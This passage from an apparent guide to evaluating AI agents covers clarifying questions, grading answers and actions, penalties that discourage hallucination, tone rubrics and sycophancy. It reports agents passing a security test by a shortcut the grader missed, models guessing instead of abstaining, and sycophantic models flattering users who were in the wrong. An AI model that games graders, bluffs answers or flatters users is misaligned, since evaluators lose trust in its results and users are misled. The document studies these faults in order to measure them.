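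Shortening a request can also turn it into a different request that is perfectly clear. If evaluators cut the age range from "find all users aged 18 to 34", an agent that lists every user has understood the request it was given. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) filters out such cases by running agents on each shortened request. If every trial fails but ends in the same state, an LLM judge checks whether the agents have correctly done a different task. The researchers sort the remaining requests by whether agents always fail, sometimes succeed or reliably infer what is missing. The last group is useful for testing whether agents ask unnecessary questions.

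One condition in AM-Bench is harder to defend because it removes the restrictions from the request entirely but still grades agents against them. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of these runs, followed the restrictions in 4.7%, and never did both in the same run. An agent with no reason to suspect a restriction has not misunderstood the request, so the score of zero mainly shows that users need to state their restrictions. A fairer version would leave a clue, such as a file marked confidential, and check whether the agent asks before opening it.

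Even when the request is fair, the grader may still score the agent on the original task. In one PersonaCUABench run, a simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it, and the user gave it the top rating, but the checker recorded a failure because no offer had been sent. Stops that the user had requested made up 11.2% of the cases that lost points.

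### The experiment in three conditions

To measure how well an agent copes with missing information, evaluators run the same tasks in three conditions. In the first, the agent gets the full request. In the second, they withhold something that it needs. In the third, they withhold the same thing but let the agent ask for it. If the success rates are F, W and A, the share of the loss that asking recovers is:

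share recovered = (A − W) / (F − W)

Suppose the shop's agent succeeds in 80% of trials with full information, 50% with information withheld and 68% when it can ask for what's missing. Withholding the information lowers the success rate by 30 percentage points and letting the agent ask raises it by 18, so the agent recovers 60% of the loss. It could have failed to recover the other 40% because it didn't ask, asked about the wrong thing or ignored the answer, and evaluators have to read transcripts to find out which.

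The share is unstable when the loss is small. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with full information and 76% when it is withheld, a chance difference of two points in the third condition changes the share by 50 percentage points. Evaluators should therefore publish all three success rates alongside the share.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this design on 500 software problems. GPT-4o shortened each problem report until it lacked the details needed for a repair, and a simulated user had the full version. When Claude Sonnet 4 could ask the user questions, it reached 89% of the success rate it had with full information. This figure includes problems the agent would have solved without asking, so it is higher than the share of the loss recovered. In the invented case, it would be 68/80, or 85%, for the agent that asked questions and 50/80, or 62.5%, for one that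 never did.

The researchers also required the agents to ask questions here, because most of them otherwise started work without asking. The experiment therefore measured how well agents question a user and apply the answers, not whether they would have noticed the gap on their own.

Pu and colleagues left the choice to the agent. On 100 tool-use tasks from the benchmark MCP-Atlas, they counted a task as solved if at least one of three trials succeeded. The table gives their results for four of the models, with the share recovered calculated from them:

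| Model | Full request | Withheld | Withheld, may ask | Share recovered | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 67% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 55% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 43% | 50% |

The two scores are perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model had already solved at least once. On a fresh run, these models would probably score below 100%, which would make the loss smaller and the share recovered larger.

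Agents recovered much less on HiL-Bench, where they have to discover several gaps in each task's information as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to decide what to ask. Since agents could solve almost none of these tasks without asking, its questions recovered roughly 40% of the performance lost to the missing information. On the software tasks, the best result with questions was 9.4%. These results are low partly because an agent that misses one gap fails the task, so finding two of three missing facts doesn't raise its pass rate.

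### Requirements revealed over several turns

Many users work out some of what they want only after seeing what the agent has made, so the agent can't get the complete request by asking questions at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation on 75 programming tasks. A simulated developer began with a vague request, inspected the agent's code and added requirements one at a time. Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start and 26.7% when they came gradually. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%.

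Misunderstanding accounts for only part of that drop. The researchers broke each task into smaller goals and had a model check which ones the agent's code addressed. By the end, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, yet about three quarters of their solutions failed the tests.

An LLM judge also labelled why a set of runs had failed, and could give each run more than one label. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misinterpretations or bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% were cases where the simulated developer never mentioned a necessary requirement, which is a fault in the test. Most of the drop was therefore not due to poor understanding.

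The ranking of agents can depend on how long the conversation lasts. In Wu, Luo and colleagues' *UserSWE* (2026), eleven agents repaired software for a simulated developer who was sometimes vague and sometimes mistaken about the cause of the problem. The tests ran after every turn. Some of the results:

| Agent's model | Solved within 1 turn | Within 3 turns | Within 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9% | 62.5% | 76.4% |
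| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0% | 66.7% | 80.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.5% | 55.6% | 81.9% |

The test has 72 tasks, so the differences in the last column amount to a few tasks and may be chance, but Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 14 tasks in the first turn. The gains in later turns don't come only from understanding the request better, because the developer also reported failures that the agent could then correct.

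Wu and colleagues examined 13,530 real coding sessions and found that only 19% opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause. When they replaced a developer whose clarity and correctness varied with one who was always clear and correct, three of the four agents they tested scored higher.

### Scoring the choice to ask, assume or decline

When a request has a gap, an agent can ask, look for the answer itself, make an assumption or decline to act. The right choice depends on facts that the evaluators control, so the shop can vary the account behind the same message, "My order came broken, sort it out":

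| What the agent finds | Right choice | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| One recent order | Treat that order as the broken one | A needless question about which order |
| A lamp and a set of glasses, with no further clue | Ask which one broke | Any refund before the answer, even for the lamp |
| The same two orders, and a courier's report of damage to the lamp | Assume the lamp, and say so | Refunding the glasses, or asking for what the report already contains |
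| A customer who fails the identity check | Decline, and explain what the customer can do next | A refund, or endless further questions |

The score must not reward an agent that declines every request or abstains on every factual question. τ-bench had a similar flaw, because it rewarded an agent that did nothing.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested whether agents ask for clarification when they need it by randomly giving them either a full or a shortened problem report. Asking about a full report counted as a false alarm, and not asking about a shortened one counted as a miss. When the prompt allowed questions but didn't stress them, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 44% of the shortened reports. When the prompt stressed that success depended on asking, the model missed 18% and raised a false alarm on 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so it was right exactly half the time. Whether an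 agent asks therefore depends partly on how the prompt is worded, so evaluators should publish the prompt.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves. *Precision* is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and *recall* is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps, and only four of the questions are relevant and each resolves one gap, its recall is 80%, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.5% on the database tasks, the best result in the study. GPT-5.4 had the same precision as Opus but found 22.7% of the gaps, compared with 61.2% for Opus.

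Ask-F1 treats asking an unnecessary question and failing to ask a necessary one as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose that 20 of the shop's next 100 customers have two recent orders and don't say which one broke. Each question costs the shop $2 in delay and irritation, a wrong refund costs $40, and an agent that guesses is right half the time.

| Agent | Questions | Wrong refunds | Ask-F1 | Cost |
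|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks every customer | 100 | 0 | 33% | $200 |
| Never asks | 0 | 10 | 0% | $400 |
| Asks all 20 unclear customers and 20 clear ones | 40 | 0 | 67% | $80 |
| Asks 10 of the unclear customers, guesses for the rest | 10 | 5 | 67% | $220 |

The last two agents have the same Ask-F1, but one costs the shop almost three times as much. With these prices, the agent should ask whenever its chance of picking the wrong order is above 5%, since 5% of $40 is $2.

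Some benchmarks implicitly penalize questions through their scoring rules. In UserSWE, an agent that solves a single-problem task scores (5 − k + 1)/5, where k is the number of turns used and a turn without a code change counts as half a turn. An agent that guesses correctly at once gets 1.0, one that asks a question and then succeeds gets 0.9, and one that guesses wrong and succeeds on the next turn gets 0.8. Asking therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more likely to be wrong than right. This rule may suit code changes, which the developer can reject, but it is far too lenient on guesses about refunds.

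Pu and colleagues instead report how much performance improves per question. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from being able to ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many. Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 trials when told that the user was ready to answer, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the available user and 16.7 with the executive, so the 142 additional questions added about nine points.

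### When an agent should ask

The case for agents asking more questions is that they currently leave most gaps in a request unmentioned, and the user may not discover a wrong assumption until the work is done. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, separates details that an agent could infer from the user's history from those that only the user knows. The best agent asked for 44.3% of the second kind.

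Agents often ask poor questions, so making them ask more may not help. In iPrefBench, 23 to 40% of the questions were unnecessary. In PersonaCUABench, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to recover the lost performance. Users who get several irrelevant questions may also stop reading them and answer the important one carelessly.

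Asking at the very start also misses some gaps that become visible only once the agent begins work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. In Ambig-SWE, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked only about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per task as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

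Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, turn the trade-off into a mathematical model, in a tradition that they trace to work by Horvitz in 1999. In the model, one person supervises several agents. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask the person or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Searches, interruptions, answers and delays all have a cost. If the fact is on record with probability p, and a search finds a recorded fact with probability α, then after k failed searches the next one succeeds with probability:

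q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the courier reported the damage, and that each search finds an existing report 80% of the time. The first search then has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, a second search has a 13% chance, and if that fails too, a third has a 3% chance. The agent should therefore search once, perhaps twice, and then ask.

In the model, having more independent work can also make it worth asking sooner, because an agent with other work to do loses little time while it waits. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that earlier methods mostly set a confidence threshold for asking and assume that an answer is equally useful at any stage. Wang and colleagues also simplify, notably by assuming that the person always answers correctly and that the agents know the probabilities.

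Both sides would accept much the same behaviour for the broken order. The agent should first read the account, since that requires nothing from the customer. If the account doesn't show which item arrived broken, the agent should ask one question that names both, "Was it the lamp or the glasses that arrived broken?", and it can request the identity details in the same message. It should ask before issuing the refund, because money is hard to take back from a customer. A coding agent that is unsure what to call a new button can reasonably pick a name and mention it. A test that penalised it for not asking would measure only whether it follows a rule about asking questions.

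## Measuring the accuracy of answers and actions

Once the agent has found that the lamp broke, it still has to refund the right amount and describe the refund accurately to the customer. How evaluators check this depends on what the agent produces. Each kind of check sometimes accepts incorrect work (a false pass) or rejects correct work (a false fail).

| Result | Usual check | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
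|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Match with the expected answer, exactly or within a tolerance | A lucky guess | The right answer in an unexpected format |
| Action | Compare the final database with the expected one | The right final state, reached by a forbidden route | A correct refund with a differently worded note attached |
| Code | Run tests | A repair that breaks in a situation the tests leave out | A correct program saved where the tests don't look |
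| Report | Check that sources support the claims and that the required facts are there | A faithful summary of an unreliable source | A true claim whose source the judge can't open |

### Short answers

Exact matching suits an order number, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer useless. Measurements need a tolerance, as the rounding fault in CORE-Bench showed, and the size of that tolerance should depend on how the answer will be used. A 1% tolerance is sensible for the weight of a parcel, but on a $48 refund it would accept $47.60 as correct.

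Some graders have a category between correct and incorrect. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) ask for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The expected answer is 24.8, so their grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

A grader may also rely on a format that nobody mentioned to the agent. The checker for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, is designed for answers that start with "Answer:". Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about format lowered scores by 5.3%.

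Lucky guesses are most common when there are few possible answers. If the shop asks whether its policy allows a refund, and the correct answer is yes in half the test cases, an agent that guesses at random will be right about half the time. Asking how much the policy allows makes a lucky guess much less likely.

### Actions

For actions, the grader checks the state of the environment and ignores what the agent says or the screen shows. WebArena, for example, checks that an order exists in the shop's records, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order was recorded.

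The final state doesn't always show what produced it. In one type of CVE-Bench attack, the agent has to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so agents could pass by contacting it themselves, without attacking the application. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious because the agents kept passing, and blocked the direct route. Success rates then fell by 10%.

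False fails often occur because the grader compares too many details. If the answer key gives the reason for a refund as "damaged in transit" and the agent enters "arrived broken", a grader that compares whole records will fail a correct refund. The grader should require exact matches for the customer, item, amount and payment method, but accept any sensible reason.

### Code

SWE-bench Verified runs two groups of tests on each repair. Tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, so a repair that fixes one feature by breaking another doesn't pass.

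A repair can pass both groups of tests and still be wrong. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis that found incorrect repairs passing on 7.7% of tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark. Developers can measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, to find code that no test runs. But a test may run a line of code without checking its result, so high coverage doesn't prove that the tests are good.

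Tests can also reject correct work. Anthropic describes Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. Some tests also give different results on the same code, for example because they depend on timing. Running the reference solution 20 times before release will expose many of these.

### Reports

When an agent writes a report, there is no single right answer to compare it with. Anthropic suggests checking whether the sources support the report's claims, whether the report contains the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative or just the first ones the agent found.

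Support and coverage are easy to quantify. Support is the share of the report's claims that its sources back up. Coverage is the share of facts on a list, written by experts beforehand, that the report contains. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) points out that well-known methods for checking long answers split an answer into claims and verify each one, but don't check whether the answer left out anything it should have included.

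Suppose the shop's manager asks two agents why so many lamps arrive broken, and the warehouse staff list eight facts that a good report must contain. The first agent's report makes four claims, all supported, and covers two of the eight facts. The second agent's report makes 20 claims, of which 16 are supported, and covers seven facts. The first report scores higher on support, 100% to 80%, but lower on coverage, 25% to 88%. A manager who looked only at the support score would choose the first report, which omits six of the eight facts.

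A supported claim can still be false. If the shop's help page gives last year's refund policy, an agent that quotes it accurately passes the support check but misinforms the customer. The check can also reject a true claim if the web page has changed since the agent read it or the judge can't open the document. Saving a copy of everything the agent read prevents most of these failures.

The same check works on ordinary replies to customers. For example, "The money will reach your card within five days" is a factual claim that needs support from the policy or the payment system, even if the refund itself is correct.

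### What partial credit hides

Suppose the agent asks which item broke, verifies the customer's identity, refunds $84 instead of $48, and truthfully reports the $84 refund. The shop gives 25 points each for the question, the identity check, the correct amount and a truthful report. The agent earns 75 out of 100, even though the shop has lost $36 and someone has to ask the customer to return it.

Another agent asks the same question, verifies the customer and then gets an error from the refund tool. It tells the customer that the refund hasn't gone through and that a colleague will finish it. This agent also scores 75, although staff need only a few minutes to fix its failure.

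Averaging scores across trials loses more information, including how often an agent completes the whole task. An agent that earns 75 points in every trial but never completes a refund correctly has the same average as one that earns 100 in three quarters of its trials and 0 in the rest. Easy steps also raise the scores of nearly useless agents, because an agent that verifies every customer and then stops still earns 25 points per trial.

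Partial credit still helps developers find the step to fix. But when deciding whether to release the agent, the shop should look at the share of fully correct trials and, separately, the number of harmful errors, such as overpayments.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. An agent with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and 0 by saying it doesn't know. Guessing therefore scores better on average whenever the agent has any chance of being right.

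*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM to score answers out of 10, and its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. SWE-bench, one of the nine, fails an agent equally whether it submits a wrong repair or admits that it couldn't find a correct one.

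Evaluators can remove this incentive by charging for mistakes. They choose a confidence threshold t and give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If the agent has probability p of being right, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering improves the expected score only above that level of confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, and the score is plain accuracy.

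In this invented comparison, two agents answer the same 100 questions about the shop's products:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Plain accuracy | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −200 |
| Agent B | 60 | 5 | 35 | 60 | 55 | 15 |

Agent A scores higher on plain accuracy, 70 to 60, but B scores higher under the rule at t = 0.5, 55 to 40. The two agents tie at a threshold of about 0.29. If they gave the same answers to the 65 questions that both attempted, A got 10 of the other 35 right, or 29%. Whether A should have attempted those 35 depends on whether a 29% chance of a correct answer is good enough.

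Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, gives Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. These exams tell students the scoring rule in advance. Most language model tests that penalise errors don't tell the model the rule, so Kalai and colleagues propose stating it in the prompt.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

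Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis asked 36 models 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software, without giving them any tools. They told the models in the prompt that it was better to abstain than to answer wrongly. Their index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. They also report a *hallucination rate*, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

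Only three models had an index above zero in November 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%. From those figures, Haiku's index is about −6 and GPT-5's is about −10, so Haiku ranks higher despite giving far fewer correct answers.

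OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives one reason small models can do well at abstaining. A model with no ability in Māori can abstain when given a question in that language, while a model with limited ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

The benchmark's makers chose questions that leading models found hard, so these models are wrong much less often on ordinary questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0 on the index and rank fourth out of 36. Accuracy should therefore appear beside the index score.

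Scores rose over the following months. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, and a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis reported that, across 86 models, scores on the published and secret questions differed by 0.2 points on average. The gap would probably be larger if models had memorised the published answers.

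Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when models know the scoring rule. In February 2026 they ran four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The net score here is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions:

| Model | Right answers, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 18 |
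| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 14 |

When the prompt didn't state the rule, Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers of the four models but a better net score than GPT-5 and Grok 4, because it abstained on about a third of the questions. Stating the rule improved all four models' net scores and put GPT-5 and Grok 4 ahead of Opus. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero even when the prompt stated the rule, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

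The team also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the prompt didn't state the rule, the safeguard raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 28 but cut its right answers from 49 to 42. The other three models showed the same pattern. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it greatly reduced errors.

A model that abstains when unsure can also score lower on accuracy than a model that knows no more but guesses. On the same questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so most of the original gap in accuracy was due to abstention.

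Some newer models still guess often. *Jais 3* (November 2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, compares them with other models on SimpleQA Verified. Two of the three leading commercial models guessed on almost every question they couldn't answer correctly, while all six Jais 3 models mostly abstained. These are the developers' own results, but they show that developers can change a model's tendency to guess.

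Models do worse at supporting claims with sources than at giving short answers. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on a test in which models answer open-ended questions and cite a source for each factual claim. A judge then opens the sources to check whether they support the claims. The average hallucination rate was 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Among Claude models, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus. The best setup tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a rate of about 30%. Many of the remaining errors were claims that the cited source didn't support, so a grader that only checks that the source exists would miss them.

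### Choosing the penalty

A penalty for wrong answers seems arbitrary unless someone knows how much harm a wrong answer does, and that harm varies widely. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of a lift. The penalty can be wrong even within one subject. Doshi (2026) argues in *Beyond Accuracy* that tests of medical advice treat all errors as equally severe. Doshi's measure gives more weight to unsupported text that could lead a patient to act, such as instructions about treatment or mentions of high-risk drugs. Three models that behaved similarly on the surface had quite different levels of risk by this measure.

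However, leaving out the penalty is the same as setting it at zero, which implies that a wrong answer does no more harm than "I don't know". For a shop that issues refunds, a rough estimate is almost certainly more accurate than zero.

*Do I Really Know?* takes another approach.

This 2026 paper scores abstention with two measures that need no penalty. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, and recall is the share of questions the model attempts out of those it knows the answer to. In the invented comparison, agent A has a precision of 70% and agent B 92%. B's recall is harder to calculate because nobody can tell how many of its 35 abstentions were on questions it could have answered. Combining the two measures into one score, as Ask-F1 does for clarifying questions, requires choosing weights again.

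The shop can often choose between agents with only a range for the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer saves $2 of staff time compared with passing the question to a person, and a wrong one costs between $6 and $18 more than passing it on. The penalty is then between 3 and 9 points, and the threshold is between 0.75 and 0.9. Agent B beats agent A at every threshold above 0.29, so the shop can choose B without a more exact cost. If the ranking of the two agents changed within the range, the shop would need a better estimate.

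The appropriate penalty for a wrong answer differs between shops, so evaluators should publish the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions so that anyone can calculate a score with their own penalty. They should also say whether the prompt stated the scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues concede that customers rarely tell a model how confident it should be before it answers, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. But a shop can put a confidence threshold in its agent's instructions, and it should then test the agent with those same instructions.

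## Measuring tone

An agent can refund the right amount, report it truthfully and still lose the customer by sounding cold or insincere. The database doesn't record tone, so evaluators have to judge it from the agent's messages.

### Turning tone into criteria

"Appropriate tone" is too broad for a grader to apply, but evaluators can break it into features that a reader can point to in a message. For the shop, the main ones are courtesy, acknowledgement of the customer's problem, directness, suitable formality and the absence of flattery.

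The right tone depends on the setting. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared four published or newly written sets of criteria for supportive messages. One gives credit for practical advice, while another treats unsolicited advice as a fault. Both make sense, because a grieving person may only want to be heard, while someone with a broken lamp wants the problem solved. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained models to be direct about mathematics and law, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine, and warm only in emotional support.

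The right tone also depends on language and culture. A support agent writing in German has to address the customer as "Sie" or "du", and the wrong choice can seem stiff or overfamiliar. A rubric written for English has no criterion for this choice.

### A rubric for the annoyed customer

The shop could grade the agent's first reply to "My order came broken, sort it out" with five yes-or-no questions:

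| Criterion | Question for the grader | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Does the reply express regret about the broken order? | "Sorry for any inconvenience" fails, because it would fit any complaint |
| Directness | Does the reply reach its main question by the second sentence? | A one-sentence apology may come first |
| Courtesy | Is the reply free of blame, sarcasm and impatience? | "Please tell me which item broke" passes |
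| Formality | Is the reply in everyday English, without slang or legal phrases? | "I'm" and "it's" pass |
| No flattery | Is the reply free of praise for the customer? | "Thanks for letting us know" passes |

This reply passes all five: "I'm sorry your order arrived broken. Was it the lamp or the glasses? Please also send me your postcode so I can check your account, and then I'll get this sorted."

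The following reply is courteous and asks for the same information, but it fails because it flatters the customer and puts three sentences before the question: "Thank you so much for reaching out! You sound like a really careful shopper, and your happiness means everything to us. I'm so sorry that your order arrived broken. Could you tell me whether it was the lamp or the glasses, and send me your postcode?"

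The rubric suits only this customer. If the customer had written that the lamp was a present for a dying parent, the first reply would still pass all five questions but would be too brisk.

### Four ways to collect judgements

Evaluators can ask raters to score tone on a scale, choose the better of two replies, or answer yes-or-no questions like those above. They can also look at how real customers react.

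Rating scales can measure degrees of courtesy, but people use them differently. Shi and colleagues had three to five people rate the empathy of each reply from 1 to 5. The raters' averages and spreads differed widely, but when comparing answers to the same question, the raters generally favored the same reply. The researchers therefore converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and compared LLM judges' choices with them. GPT-4o agreed with the human preference in 78% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, though both were less reliable when the difference was subtle.

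Pairwise preference works well for choosing between two versions of an agent. It can't establish that either is good enough to release, because the better of two rude replies still wins. Yes-or-no criteria let developers set a minimum standard and see what to fix, but a reply can meet every criterion and still sound wrong, as in the example of the dying parent.

Only customers' reactions come from the people the tone is for. But Anthropic warns that user feedback is sparse, comes from a self-selected group and rarely explains what went wrong. A customer may also click "thumbs up" because they are pleased about the $48, whatever the wording. The shop could use yes-or-no criteria to decide on a release, pairwise comparisons to choose between acceptable versions, and customers' reactions to check that the criteria matter to them.

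### How far raters agree

Kumar and colleagues took 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three LLMs judged them on 21 criteria, which produced 3,150 expert, 2,844 crowd and 3,150 LLM judgements. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. Some of their results, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the LLM judge:

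| Criterion | Between experts | Experts and LLM judge | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Shows an understanding of the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Shows understanding by paraphrasing | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Median of all 21 criteria | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

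The experts agreed most on behaviour they could observe directly, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed less when they had to infer what one person understood or how the other would feel. The single criterion in Anthropic's refund example that the agent "showed empathy" resembles the third row of the table, so there is reason to be wary of it.

The LLM judge's median is slightly above the experts', but this doesn't show that it is better than an expert, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts, which is a steadier standard than any one of them. The judge also did badly at recognising dismissive replies, the fault most likely to anger the shop's customer. That result comes from only 50 conversations, but the shop should still test its own judge on dismissive replies before trusting it.

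Crowd workers gave higher average marks than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. The crowd workers on one of the four sets had an hour of training but still agreed with one another less than the experts did.

*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) reports a much smaller test with a similar result. Three of the researchers compared crowd and LLM scores for the empathy in 20 essays without knowing which was which, and a majority preferred the LLM's score for 18 of them. The team had picked the essays where the two scores differed most, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary cases.

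These studies are about empathy towards people in personal difficulty. Raters may find it easier to agree on whether a shop's agent was courteous, but the shop would have to measure whether they do.

### Whether tone is a matter of taste

Some people think tone is a matter of taste that no test can measure. The spread of individual ratings supports this view, and so does a result from Kumar and colleagues. The people who had asked for support also rated the messages on six criteria, and their ratings agreed better with the crowd's (a median kappa of 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). The experts agreed with one another, but apparently not with the people the messages were meant to help. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowd workers may both inflate their ratings to be kind, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

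However, experts would be unlikely to reach a kappa of 0.69 or 0.77 if tone were only a matter of taste. Trained people can reliably tell whether a reply asks a question, gives advice or turns the conversation to the writer, but they can't settle whether a customer wants those things. The shop should let customers, or people like them, choose between sample replies and base its criteria on their choices. Trained raters can then apply the criteria consistently, even if their own preferences differ.

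### Flattery

Customers' preferences are a poor guide to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much, because people like flattery even when it harms them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models for sycophancy. When users described something they had done or planned to do, the models affirmed it 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

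The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported in the preprint that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Tuning the shop's agent on customer ratings alone would probably make it more flattering.

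A reply can flatter a user in restrained language. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A grader that searches for exclamation marks and compliments would not flag this reply.

Judging whether an AI system affirms users too much requires a standard of comparison. Meng (2026) raised questions about the findings in the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Cheng's team conceded in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same AI system as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and they expect different amounts of agreement in each role. The experiments don't depend on the baseline in the same way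 because they compare two groups of participants.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to grade flattery where there is no right answer to check against. The researchers had 877 people rate conversations and arrived at eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as "Showed excessive flattery") and excitement. In the two samples that used the final scale, people who found a chatbot more obsequious tended to trust it less (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34), while those who found it more excited tended to trust it more (0.24 and 0.25). Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust but correlated with higher ratings for empathy (0.34 in both samples). A judge that rewards empathy may therefore also reward uncritical agreement.

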